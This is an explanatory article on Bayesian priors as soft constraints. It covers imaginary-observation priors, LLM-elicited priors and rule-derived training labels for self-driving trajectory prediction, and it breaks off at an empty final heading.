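# Encoding expert knowledge and social norms as Bayesian priors in learned models

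## What a soft constraint is, and how a prior expresses one

People often know things about a problem that a machine-learning model's training examples do not show. A Bayesian prior is one way to give the model that knowledge. It is a probability distribution over the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it describes what someone believes about them before seeing the data. This distribution is then updated using the data. Statisticians routinely write priors for models with a handful of parameters. Nobody can sensibly write one down for a neural network with millions of parameters, so some researchers turn the knowledge into labelled examples, fit the network to those first, and use the result as the prior.

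Take the speed limit. A self-driving car has to predict where the vehicles around it will be a few seconds from now, and its builders would like the prediction model to know about the limit. They could forbid every prediction that breaks it. That would be a hard constraint, a requirement that the model cannot violate whatever the observations say, and here it is wrong, because people speed. In Great Britain in 2024, according to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers in free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways. On single carriageways under the national speed limit the share was 9%. (The Department for Transport's *Accredited official statistics* rest on counters that stand away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so these shares describe the speeds drivers choose on an open road and not compliance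 across the whole network.)

The builders could also leave the rule out and let the model learn typical speeds from recorded traffic, but they would be wasting useful information. The limit is public, easy to look up, and relevant to every car on the road, including on roads where nobody has recorded any traffic. Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024), in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, use this same example: a model should expect compliance with speed regulations but must not rule out violations. They want a soft constraint, a requirement that makes violations less probable but lets sufficient evidence override it. A soft constraint is also useful because the rate of exceptions varies, in the British figures from 9% to 44% depending on the type of road. Someone who writes the rule into a model will rarely know the rate in advance, so it has to be learned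 from observations.

### Bayes' rule, and the penalty inside it

Write θ for the parameters of a model and D for the observations. Bayes' rule, in the form that Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives it, is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The term p(θ) is the prior. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that the model assigns to the observations D when its parameters have the value θ. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), which is the same for every θ, gives the posterior p(θ | D), the distribution over the parameters given the observations.

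A simple example shows how this makes a constraint soft. Suppose a model has one parameter, the share of drivers who speed on some road, and only two values are possible, 5% and 43%. Someone who trusts the sign gives the lower value a prior probability of 0.95 and the higher value 0.05. Two cars pass and one of them is speeding. That outcome is about five times as likely under the higher value, so Bayes' rule raises the higher value's probability from 5% to 21%. After ten cars, four of them speeding, its probability is 93%. If its prior probability had been zero, it would still be zero after ten thousand cars, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the data.

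In that last case, the model allows for individual offenders, since it predicts that one driver in twenty will speed, but the 5% share is a hard constraint that data from this road cannot change. An informative prior, meaning one that carries real knowledge about the problem, should allow for individual offenders and also let the data revise the estimate of how common they are.

Most neural networks do not carry a whole posterior around. Training picks a single setting of the parameters. If it picks the one where the posterior is highest, two lines of algebra connect the prior to ordinary training:

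$$\arg\max_\theta\, p(\theta \mid D) = \arg\max_\theta \left[\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta)\right]$$

$$= \arg\min_\theta \big[\underbrace{-\log p(D \mid \theta)}_{\text{training loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{(-\log p(\theta))}_{\text{penalty}}\big].$$

The first step takes logarithms and drops p(D), which does not depend on θ. The second step flips the sign. For a classifier, the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second term penalizes parameter values that are improbable under the prior.

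The best-known case is the Gaussian. If the prior says that each weight θᵢ of a network (its parameters are mostly weights, the strengths of the connections between units) follows a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the penalty becomes, up to a constant,

$$-\log p(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A Gaussian prior that gives every weight a mean of zero and the same variance is equivalent to the L2 penalty, which engineers call weight decay and use to keep weights small and curb overfitting. Anyone who trains with weight decay is therefore using a prior, even if they don't think of it that way. The correspondence also holds more generally. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes priors on weights as the counterparts of penalty terms, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) interprets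 most regularisation methods for ordinary networks as choices of prior.

The formula also shows that an informative prior needs a mean for each weight that is worth staying close to, and a variance that sets how heavily departures from that mean are penalized. The larger the variance, the more freely the observations can move the weight. A hard constraint is the limiting case in which the prior probability of some region is zero and the penalty there is infinite.

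Every other penalty is finite, so enough evidence can outweigh it. The training loss is a sum over observations and grows as they accumulate, while the penalty for any given setting of the weights stays fixed. A prior that may decide the outcome with a hundred recorded scenes may therefore hardly matter with a hundred thousand. The equivalence between priors and penalties applies only to the peak of the posterior. A full Bayesian treatment averages the predictions of all plausible parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability, and so provides a measure of uncertainty that a single penalised fit does not.

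### Which knowledge has exceptions

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) defines the field of that name as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge comes from an independent source, has a formal representation, and enters the training process explicitly. The survey sorts the field by where the knowledge comes from, how it is represented (such as by equations, logic rules or simulation results) and where it enters. Knowledge can enter through the training data, the range of models under consideration, the learning algorithm, or a final check on the finished model.

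For soft constraints, the relevant part of von Rueden and colleagues' scheme is the origin of the knowledge. Scientific knowledge covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics; it is usually stated formally, and experiments have tested it. World knowledge consists of everyday facts that almost everyone knows, such as that a bird has feathers and can fly. Expert knowledge is held by a particular group, such as physicians or engineers, who acquire it over years of practice. It tends to be informal, and the group validates it through experience. Von Rueden and colleagues do not claim that the categories are disjoint. They find that researchers tend to represent expert knowledge as probabilities or as human feedback, both of which allow for uncertainty.

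The survey's example of world knowledge, that birds can fly, has exceptions such as penguins. Everyday facts and professional judgement summarise what usually holds, and the people who hold them have checked them mostly against common cases. In *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022) argue that because world and expert knowledge can be violated, a model has to trade it off against observations, whereas scientific knowledge can directly shrink the space of possible answers. Some earlier predictors of vehicle motion use scientific knowledge this way. Some choose among candidate paths that a physical model of the car could follow, while others write the car's dynamics into the layers of the network or correct its output afterwards. A model can rule out physically impossible turns without losing any correct predictions, but if it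 rules out illegal turns, it can't predict the drivers who make them.

Even a law of physics often enters a model as a soft constraint. Von Rueden and colleagues show how to add a term to the usual loss that measures how far the predictions violate a given equation, with a coefficient that sets the term's weight. In one of their examples, a model of water temperature in a lake is penalized when its predictions imply that denser water lies above lighter water. People can treat exact knowledge as soft when that makes training easier, but they need priors for knowledge with exceptions because they cannot safely treat it as exact.

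Engineers commonly build knowledge into a network's architecture. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, looks for the same pattern at every position because its designers made it share weights across positions. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a prior over weights can have similar effects while being less rigid, since training can depart from a prior but not from an architecture.

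### Why nobody writes the prior by hand

A traffic expert would have difficulty supplying a prior for a neural network because it would have to be stated in terms of the network's weights, which *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) says have no intuitive interpretation. The expert can say that cars seldom leave the road, but not whether the connection between unit 212 in one layer and unit 87 in the next should be positive.

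More expertise would not help much, because the difficulty is partly mathematical. Fortuin points out that people have intuitions about the functions a network should compute, but the mapping from weights to functions is complicated, in part because of symmetries. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. The units in a layer of 100 can be arranged in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits. A statement about one weight therefore specifies nothing about the network's behaviour unless it is combined with statements about many others.

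The outermost layers of a network can be exceptions. The first layer of an image network often learns filters that respond to edges and stripes, and *Structured Weight Priors* uses this regularity to build a prior from Gabor filters, which describe such patterns mathematically. But this prior encodes knowledge about images in general, and it doesn't help with speed limits, which have no recognisable place in any one layer.

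In practice, most people use a Gaussian with mean zero, which they choose for convenience and often describe as uninformative. Fortuin disputes that description. In high dimensions, a standard Gaussian puts nearly all its probability on a thin spherical shell. With a million weights, for example, almost every draw has a length between 997 and 1,003. The prior therefore constrains the weights strongly, but the constraint doesn't reflect anyone's knowledge. It can also have odd effects on the network's functions. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) reports that functions drawn from such priors tend towards flat horizontal lines as networks get deeper.

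Researchers disagree about how much the choice of weight prior matters in practice. *Bayesian Neural Networks* found no strong evidence that Gaussian priors are particularly bad, and holds that the details of a weight prior can have a relatively minor effect on predictions. Fortuin replies, in effect, that the reassuring studies used small networks and simple problems. He cites later work in which networks with Gaussian priors predicted better when researchers artificially sharpened the posterior, which should not be necessary if the prior is correct. This suggests that the prior is flawed, but does not identify a better one. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) still calls it "fiendishly difficult" to find weight priors that make sense in terms of predictions, and *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the judgement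 that specifying priors is among the field's foremost unresolved problems.

To avoid this difficulty, several groups state the prior over functions instead of weights. They usually use Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose smoothness and typical size the modeller can set directly. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) cautions that a prior about a complicated function is not necessarily easier to formulate than one about weights. This seems right for the speed limit, because the rule concerns paths on a map full of lanes, signs and other cars, and setting a function's smoothness and typical size does not come close to expressing it.

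### A dataset in place of a formula

What people can do, for a rule like this, is apply it to cases. Given a scene and a possible path, a short program can often decide whether the path complies. The procedure builds on that ability. Someone applies the rule to many inputs and records the verdicts as labels; the result is a knowledge dataset, D_K. A network starts from an uninformative prior π₀ and learns to reproduce those labels, a first stage of training that bears the name knowledge task. The posterior from that stage becomes the prior for the second, in which the network trains on the observational dataset D_O, whose labels record what actually happened:

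$$\pi_K(\theta) \propto p(D_K \mid \theta)\,\pi_0(\theta), \qquad p(\theta \mid D_K, D_O) \propto p(D_O \mid \theta)\,\pi_K(\theta).$$

Both stages of training apply Bayes' rule. The first stage finds the means and variances that the expert could not specify, so nobody has to interpret a weight. The knowledge dataset acts as a set of imaginary observations, an old idea in statistics.

Schlauch and colleagues gave the explicit formulation for deep networks in a preprint posted in November 2022. Dash and colleagues had already described transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task before moving to another, as a way to build a prior for the second task from the posterior of the first. Schlauch and colleagues made the first task a rule and carried the resulting distribution forward with methods from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn tasks one after another without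 losing the earlier ones. To their knowledge, nobody had used continual learning for this purpose before. *Leveraging Informative Priors for Robust and Data-Efficient Motion Prediction* (Schlauch and Klein, 2025), a later summary for general readers, describes how traffic rules become synthetic labels, the labels yield informative priors, and the priors regularise training on observed data.

The 2024 paper by Schlauch and colleagues sets three conditions for using knowledge this way. The knowledge must relate strongly to the task the observations concern. It must translate into the thing the model predicts, so that a rule about roads, for example, becomes a label on paths. Finally, it must be possible to estimate the posterior after the first stage. For a neural network, this estimate is always an approximation because the exact calculation is intractable.

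## Expert beliefs as imaginary observations

The first training stage gives a neural network only an approximate prior, but the same procedure is exact in simpler models. In those models, a belief can be mathematically identical to a small invented dataset, and the size of that dataset is the number of observations the belief is worth.

### Good's device

The statistician I. J. Good wanted personal judgement to have a recognised place in statistics. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) wrote that a scientist who reports evidence for a hypothesis without stating an initial probability for it achieves "only a superficial appearance of objectivity". But a judgement must be expressed as a number before it can be used in a calculation. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes Good's method as treating every prior as the posterior from an imaginary earlier experiment.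 Someone who holds a belief asks what results, and how many of them, would have justified it.

For a large class of models the equivalence is literal. The exponential family includes the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions, and in it the likelihood of one observation y has the form

$$L(\theta \mid y) = h(y)\,\exp\{\theta\, T(y) - A(\theta)\},$$

where T(y) is the part of the observation that bears on θ (for a yes-or-no outcome, 1 or 0) and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A conjugate prior is one that yields a posterior of the same family as itself. Here it has the form

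$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\{\nu_0 t_0\, \theta - \nu_0 A(\theta)\}.$$

The prior is, up to a constant, the likelihood of ν₀ imaginary observations whose average T is t₀. After n real observations, the posterior has the same form, with ν₀ + n in place of ν₀ and the average of T over the real and imaginary observations together in place of t₀.

Take again the share of drivers who speed on some road. The usual prior for a share is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean μ = a/(a + b) and stands for a imaginary speeders and b imaginary compliers. The total, k = a + b, is the effective prior sample size. If s of n real cars are speeding, the posterior mean is

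$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s] = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\mu + \frac{n}{k+n}\,\frac{s}{n}.$$

Suppose an expert expects 5% of drivers to speed and is as confident as if she had watched 20 cars. Her prior is Beta(1, 19). If four of the first ten cars are speeding, her estimate rises to 5/30, or 17%, with two thirds of the weight still on the prior. After a thousand cars, 430 of them speeding, the estimate is 42%. The prior's weight shrinks according to the number of cars observed, so she could have calculated it in advance for any number of cars.

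The number of imaginary observations a prior is worth depends on how ignorance is defined. If ignorance means that every share is equally probable, Beta(1, 1) counts as no data. But θ in the formula above is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement, and on that scale Beta(1, 1) counts as one success and one failure. This difference of two observations matters for a prior worth two or three observations, but hardly at all for one worth 20.

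### Stating probabilities instead of coefficients

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, sets the log-odds of a "yes" equal to a weighted sum of the inputs, x·β. An expert finds it very awkward, if not impossible, to state a prior for the coefficients β, as she would for the weights of a network, since a coefficient of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35 for each unit of its input. But she may well know how often patients on a placebo improve.

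Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson showed in 1996 how to turn an expert's beliefs about probabilities into a prior on a model's coefficients, β. Their conditional means prior uses as many design points (chosen settings of the inputs) as the model has coefficients. At each design point x̃ⱼ, the expert gives a beta distribution, Beta(aⱼ, bⱼ), for the probability μⱼ of a "yes". If no design point is a linear combination of the others, each set of probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients, so these distributions determine the prior on β.

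That prior turns out to be very simple. The beta density at a design point is proportional to μⱼ raised to the power aⱼ − 1 times (1 − μⱼ) raised to the power bⱼ − 1. Converting it to a density over log-odds multiplies it by the derivative of the logistic function, μⱼ(1 − μⱼ), which raises both exponents by one:

$$\pi(\beta) \propto \prod_j \mu_j^{a_j}(1-\mu_j)^{b_j}, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde{x}_j\cdot\beta}}.$$

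This is the likelihood of a series of binomial experiments, with aⱼ successes in aⱼ + bⱼ trials at each design point. A doctor who believes that about 10% of patients respond to a placebo, as firmly as if they had observed ten patients, contributes ten imaginary patients on placebo, one of whom responds. The analyst appends these patients to the real data as extra rows and fits an ordinary logistic regression. Polson and Sokolov fit this regression with a sampler that attaches an auxiliary random variable to every row, real or imaginary. Given those variables, the coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, so the sampler can alternate between drawing the variables and drawing the coefficients without tuning.

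The method can also encode beliefs about functions of the coefficients that are hard to put a prior on directly. For example, the dose at which half of patients respond is a ratio of two coefficients. Polson and Sokolov suggest placing an imaginary observation at the dose where the expert expects a 50% response.

Outside such cases, priors correspond less exactly to data. Greenland and Christensen (2001), in *Data augmentation priors for Bayesian and semi-Bayes analyses*, note that the existing formulas for generalized linear models depend on two approximation steps, and they offer a correction for two regression models common in medicine. An expert's predictions may also be incompatible with one another. *A hierarchical prior for generalized linear models based on predictions* (2021) keeps the posterior robust in that case by adding a further layer of uncertainty to the predictions.

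### Twenty imaginary launches and twenty imaginary patients

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed on a launch at 31°F. At least one O-ring had failed on 7 of the 23 earlier launches on record. Polson and Sokolov fit a logistic regression of failure on temperature to these 23 launches, once with a flat prior on the two coefficients and once with two expert anchors. The anchors are Beta(8, 2) at 31°F, with a mean of 80%, and Beta(1, 9) at 81°F, with a mean of 10%. Each counts as much as ten launches. The estimated probabilities of failure, with 95% intervals in brackets, are as follows.

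| Temperature | With the two anchors | With a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 31°F | 87.3% (62–99%) | 98.8% (89–100%) |
| 50°F | 64.9% (41–87%) | 94.4% (66–100%) |
| 65°F | 36.4% (20–55%) | 57.0% (28–85%) |
| 75°F | 20.7% (9–37%) | 11.4% (1–32%) |
| 81°F | 14.3% (4–30%) | 4.4% (0–21%) |

Under the flat prior, failure at 31°F is almost certain, which is a strong conclusion from 23 launches at warmer temperatures. The prior may partly explain this, because a prior that is flat over coefficients is far from flat over probabilities. In a simulated example in *Logistic regression models* (2025), a vague prior on the coefficients puts almost all of its mass near probabilities of 0 and 1.

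The anchors flatten the curve, pulling its cold end down and its warm end up. Polson and Sokolov's results imply that the log-odds of failure between 31°F and 81°F fall by about 0.15 per degree under the flat prior and by about 0.07 with the anchors. A line through the two anchors alone, from 80% down to 10%, also falls by 0.07 per degree. Polson and Sokolov instead attribute the higher estimates at warm temperatures to a steeper slope, which they think the cold anchor forces on the curve. The anchors also narrow the interval at 81°F in log-odds. In percentage points it widens from 21 to 26, because the flat prior's estimate is closer to zero, where a probability has little room to vary.

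The example is better evidence that the arithmetic works than that expert judgement is valuable, because anyone who picks an anchor for 31°F today knows how that launch ended. The imaginary launches make up 20 of the 43 in the combined dataset, but they influence the estimate at 31°F more than that ratio suggests, because none of the real launches in the dataset took place anywhere near that temperature. An engineer who had put the risk there at 20% would have lowered the estimate considerably, and the flight record could have done little to correct her.

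With more data, a prior of the same size does very little. Polson and Sokolov also simulate a trial of a hypothetical drug for atopic dermatitis, a chronic skin disease, with 300 patients spread evenly over a placebo and four doses. The anchors, taken from published trials of similar drugs, are a 10% response on placebo and 30% at the top dose, and each again counts as ten patients. On average over 30 simulated trials, the anchors shift the estimated response rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and narrow the 95% intervals by 3 to 6%. That narrowing is about what 20 extra patients would produce, because interval width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, and going from 300 to 320 patients reduces it by 3%.

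The dermatitis simulation also has an error that the prior cannot fix. The true response on placebo is 10%, as the expert said, but the estimate is 15.5% with the anchors and 15.8% without them. The true dose-response curve rises quickly and then levels off, while the fitted one is a straight line in log-odds, so it overestimates the response on placebo. The ten imaginary patients are accurate but too few to correct this when the line is also fitted to 300 real patients.

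### Ridge regression and catalytic priors

Some familiar methods also use imaginary observations. Ridge regression, for example, is linear regression with the L2 penalty λ‖β‖², the counterpart of weight decay in a network. Polson and Sokolov prove that it gives the same answer as ordinary least squares on a dataset with one extra row per coefficient. In the row for coefficient j, input j is √λ, and the other inputs and the response are zero. Each row is a made-up case in which the input had no effect. The conditional means prior replaces these generic rows with cases about which an expert has an opinion.

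Catalytic priors, which Huang, Stein, Rubin and Kou introduced in 2020, get their imaginary observations from a second model. The analyst fits a simple model to the real data, for instance one that ignores all inputs and predicts the average. She then draws M synthetic cases from it and uses them as a prior for the complicated model she actually wants:

$$\pi(\beta) \propto \Big[\, f(y'_1 \mid x'_1, \beta) \cdots f(y'_M \mid x'_M, \beta) \,\Big]^{1/\tau}.$$

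Here x′ and y′ are the inputs and outcomes of the synthetic cases, f is the likelihood under the complicated model, and a larger τ gives each synthetic case less weight. *Catalytic Priors* (2022) shows that in linear regression the result is a Gaussian prior. It acts like a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards the simple model's estimates instead of zero. The simple model need not be a special case of the complicated one; *Bayesian inference on Cox regression models using catalytic prior distributions* (2023) mentions pairing a tree with a linear model.

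The formula for a catalytic prior looks almost the same as the one for expert beliefs, but the synthetic cases come from the data the analyst already has. Polson and Sokolov conclude that a catalytic prior does not carry external knowledge. It makes an unstable fit more stable, which is often useful.

### Language models in place of the expert

Interviewing experts takes time and money, so several groups have questioned large language models instead. Of these efforts, *Automated prior elicitation from large language models for Bayesian logistic regression* (Gouk and Gao, 2024) is the closest to Good's device, with a language model replacing the expert as the source of a knowledge dataset. The method has the language model generate synthetic inputs, models the distribution over labels that the language model associates with them, and uses the result as a prior for logistic regression.

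Other groups skip the dataset and ask for the coefficients directly. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), language models propose and justify priors for a regression on heart disease. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, combine 100 elicited Gaussians into one prior. With this prior, a model for detecting urinary infections reached the same accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in label collection. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reads the prior from the language model's internal numerical scores. On ten public datasets, the resulting predictions beat those of existing approaches when the training and test data differed systematically.

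The most careful test so far, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026), was less encouraging. It compared elicited priors with the best conventional priors centred on zero. To ensure that the language model had not memorised the data, Zou and Liu used 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training had ended. The elicited prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% when there were 20 sales to learn from, but the gain disappeared with 100. On 18 further problems, selected by a fixed rule, the elicited prior helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, hurt on four, by 8.8 to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four problems where it hurt were artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so the worst losses may be avoidable.

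Zou and Liu also traced where the knowledge comes from. When they replaced the names of the inputs with placeholders, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time, with mean zero and variance one. They also tested the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on three problems whose answers followed from physical or economic formulas that the prompt left out. It got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. These results suggest that language models are decent at predicting the direction of an effect but poor at predicting its size.

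A language model is a worse source for k, the number of observations its belief is worth. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models for 400 population statistics, such as the prevalence of a disease in some country, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, intervals that are too narrow greatly overstate k. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped around the truth, intervals with 44% coverage are 3.4 times too narrow, and the belief behind them is worth about one eleventh of the observations they imply. At 9% coverage it is worth about one three-hundredth. Hobor and colleagues could mostly repair the coverage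 by widening the intervals, using questions with known answers to decide by how much.

Asking a language model repeatedly does not help either. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes merging the priors of several language-model agents into one. A classical way to merge priors is to add up the imaginary observations behind each, which is correct if the sources err independently. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies, and that the average of 20 draws was no closer to the truth than a single draw. Adding up such draws counts the same imaginary observations 20 times, so the merged prior narrows around the same wrong value as the number of draws grows.

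It is safer to ask a language model only for the prior and to apply Bayes' rule with ordinary software. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models answering without a reasoning step could not reliably compute even simple posteriors.

### Whether invented data can add information

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* that imaginary observations add no information in one common situation. They measure this with Fisher information, which describes how sharply the likelihood of some data singles out the true value of a parameter θ. Fisher information grows in proportion to the number of independent observations, and it limits how precise an estimate can be.

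Suppose that an analyst has a sample X, fits some generator to it, and draws synthetic data S from the generator. The log-likelihood of everything she now has splits into two parts:

$$\log p(X, S \mid \theta) = \log p(X \mid \theta) + \log q(S \mid X).$$

Once X is fixed, the generator is fixed too, and the probability of drawing S no longer depends on θ. The second term is then constant in θ, so its derivatives are zero, and the Fisher information of X and S together equals that of X alone. This is also why resampling the same data more often can't shrink a standard error. The theorem applies to catalytic priors, which add the assumption that the truth lies near the simple model. That assumption reduces the variance of the estimates and may bias them.

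An expert's rule is different because it does not come from the sample. Dale and colleagues accept this, and hold that synthetic data are best understood as a way of expressing prior knowledge. Their example is adding rotated copies of images so that an object detector learns that orientation is irrelevant. They also state that their argument does not cover using synthetic data to improve predictive models, such as a traffic predictor.

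The reply is sound, but "outside the sample" covers two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge drawn from past observations, such as a doctor's belief about placebo response based on patients she has seen. A second theorem from Dale and colleagues applies here: synthetic data can never contain more Fisher information than the real data behind them. If the doctor has seen 40 patients, she cannot supply more than 40 patients' worth of evidence, however many imaginary patients she adds. If some of the 40 are also in the trial, the analysis counts them twice.

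A speed limit is not based on observations of drivers in this way. A program that labels paths by the limit produces the same labels whether 5% or 43% of drivers speed, so the labels carry no Fisher information about that share. They express a belief that the limit influences how people drive. This belief is reasonable and can enter Bayes' rule as a prior, but producing more labels does not support it, so someone has to justify it on other grounds.

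This matters because a program can label a million scenes overnight by applying the speed limit. If each label counted as an observation, a thousand recorded scenes would have only 0.1% of the total weight. Dale and colleagues call it "plainly bad modeling" to treat easily generated synthetic data like real data, and Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) warn in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* that it can lead to bias and invalid conclusions.

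The remedy is to separate the number of imaginary observations from their weight. The factor 1/τ in a catalytic prior does this, as does the method in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025), which uses the output of a generative model as imaginary data. As *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026) describes that method, each real observation has a weight of 1 on average, and the m generated observations have a total weight of α, or α/m each. Generating ten times as many observations therefore leaves their total weight unchanged. The analyst still has to choose α, however many observations the model generates.

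## Turning a rule into labelled training data

In both driving studies, Schlauch and colleagues build the knowledge dataset from the rule that vehicles stay on the drivable surface. A network can learn this rule only if the labels refer to something it predicts.

### Prediction as a choice among fixed paths

*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that both studies build on. Its input is an overhead picture of the scene, rotated so that the car whose path is being predicted faces upwards, along with that car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. The picture shows the map and the recent movements of everyone on the road. The network outputs a probability for each path in a fixed set of candidates. Using separate candidates avoids a problem with predictors that output a single path, which tend to average over the possibilities. If a car might turn right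 or go straight, such a predictor tends to give a path halfway between the two.

To build the set, Phan-Minh and colleagues sample 20,000 recorded paths and choose a coverage bound in metres. One path covers another if the two stay within that distance of each other at every moment. Finding the smallest set that covers all 20,000 is computationally intractable, so the program repeatedly adds the path that covers the most paths not yet covered. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, a bound of 2 metres gives 2,206 candidate six-second paths, 4 metres gives 415 and 8 metres gives 64.

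The 415 candidate paths all start from the car's current position and have the same shapes in every scene. A program can therefore lay them over any map and check which stay on the road.

### Two labellings of one scene

Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020) devised the labels for the drivable-surface rule in *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*. A candidate trajectory gets a 1 if it lies entirely inside the drivable area and a 0 otherwise. The observational dataset uses the same candidates but gives a 1 only to the one with the smallest average distance from the path the driver took.

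Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a side street on the left, and there are only five candidates. The driver goes straight on.

| Candidate path | Label from the rule | Label from the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops before the junction | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Goes straight on | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Drifts right, over the kerb | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Turns left into the side street | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Turns left too early, over the corner | 0 | 0 |

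The rule gives the vector (1,1,0,1,0) and the observation gives (0,1,0,0,0). Each needs its own loss. Write fₖ for the network's score for candidate k and rₖ for the rule's label. The rule poses five separate yes-or-no questions, so the logistic function σ turns each score into a probability on its own, as in logistic regression, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_K = -\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big[\,r_k \log \sigma(f_k) + (1-r_k)\log(1-\sigma(f_k))\,\big].$$

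In the observation exactly one candidate is correct. The softmax function therefore makes the five probabilities add up to one, and the loss is the categorical cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the correct candidate c (here, candidate 2):

$$L_O = -\log \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{f_j}}.$$

Schlauch and colleagues (2024) point out that the two tasks differ only in their labels and losses. The network and the form of its output stay the same, so what it learns from the rule can carry over to the observations.

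Suppose that training on the rule has given the three drivable candidates a score of 2 and the other two a score of −2. Softmax then gives each drivable candidate a probability of 33% and each of the others 0.6%. The observation loss is 1.11, compared with 1.61 for a network that considers all five equally likely. More training on the rule will hardly help, because a network that scores the three drivable candidates alike cannot get below log 3, or 1.10. The network can only learn which drivable path drivers tend to take from observations. With 415 candidates, 100 of them drivable, the rule could reduce the loss from 6.03 to 4.61.

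In practice, the network will not score the drivable candidates identically, which can create an unintended preference. The score in the knowledge task is the log-odds that a candidate stays on the road, and softmax makes each candidate's probability proportional to its odds of doing so. If the network gives one candidate a 99% chance of staying on the road and another a 90% chance, the odds are 99 and 9, so the first is 11 times as probable. A car that barely moves stays on the road almost anywhere, so training on the rule probably favours slow paths, and training on the observations has to correct this.

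*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) argues that driving logs cannot teach traffic rules directly, because training would need examples of violations as well as compliance. A fixed set of candidate paths provides both in nearly every scene, even though nobody drove most of the paths. The 32,186 training observations in NuScenes have one positive label each, but applying the rule to every candidate in the same scenes gives 13.4 million yes-or-no labels. Boulton and colleagues note that map data alone can supply arbitrarily many more. Neighbouring candidates usually get the same label, so these labels carry far less information than 13.4 million independent observations would.

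### When the nearest candidate is off the road

A bound of 4 metres is coarse because it is about the width of a traffic lane. If a car passes close to the kerb, its nearest candidate may run along the pavement. Suppose the driver in the example goes straight on but stays so far to the right that candidate 3 is closer to her path than candidate 2. The observation label then becomes (0,0,1,0,0), although she never left the road. With the scores above, the loss for this scene is 5.1 instead of 1.1.

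Schlauch and colleagues raised this problem in 2022. They assume that the real path lies in the drivable area, but not that the candidate nearest to it does. The 4-metre bound does not strictly limit the error either, because it holds only for the sampled paths. It also applies to the largest gap between two paths, whereas the label goes to the candidate with the smallest average gap.

The mismatch is a reason to keep even this rule soft, because a hard constraint would give the labelled candidate zero probability and make the loss infinite. A finer set of candidates reduces the mismatch but makes the choice harder, with 2,206 options at 2 metres. The builders could instead label the nearest drivable candidate, but then the data would no longer show the drivers who really leave the road.

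It also affects how to read drivable-area compliance, the share of predicted paths that stay on the drivable surface. A network that reproduced its observation labels perfectly would score below 100% if some of the nearest candidates were off the road. Boulton and colleagues expect a perfect model to score 100% on Argoverse, another public driving dataset, because every vehicle recorded there is on the drivable surface, but that reasoning applies to the real paths rather than the nearest candidates.

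Whoever writes the labelling program also has to decide what counts as staying on the road. Schlauch and colleagues (2024) check only the way-points of each path, which in NuScenes are half a second apart. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time, so a path can clip a corner between two way-points and still pass the check. The paths also have no width, so one that runs 30 centimetres inside the kerb counts as drivable, although about a third of a real car's width would be over the pavement.

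### Where labels come from

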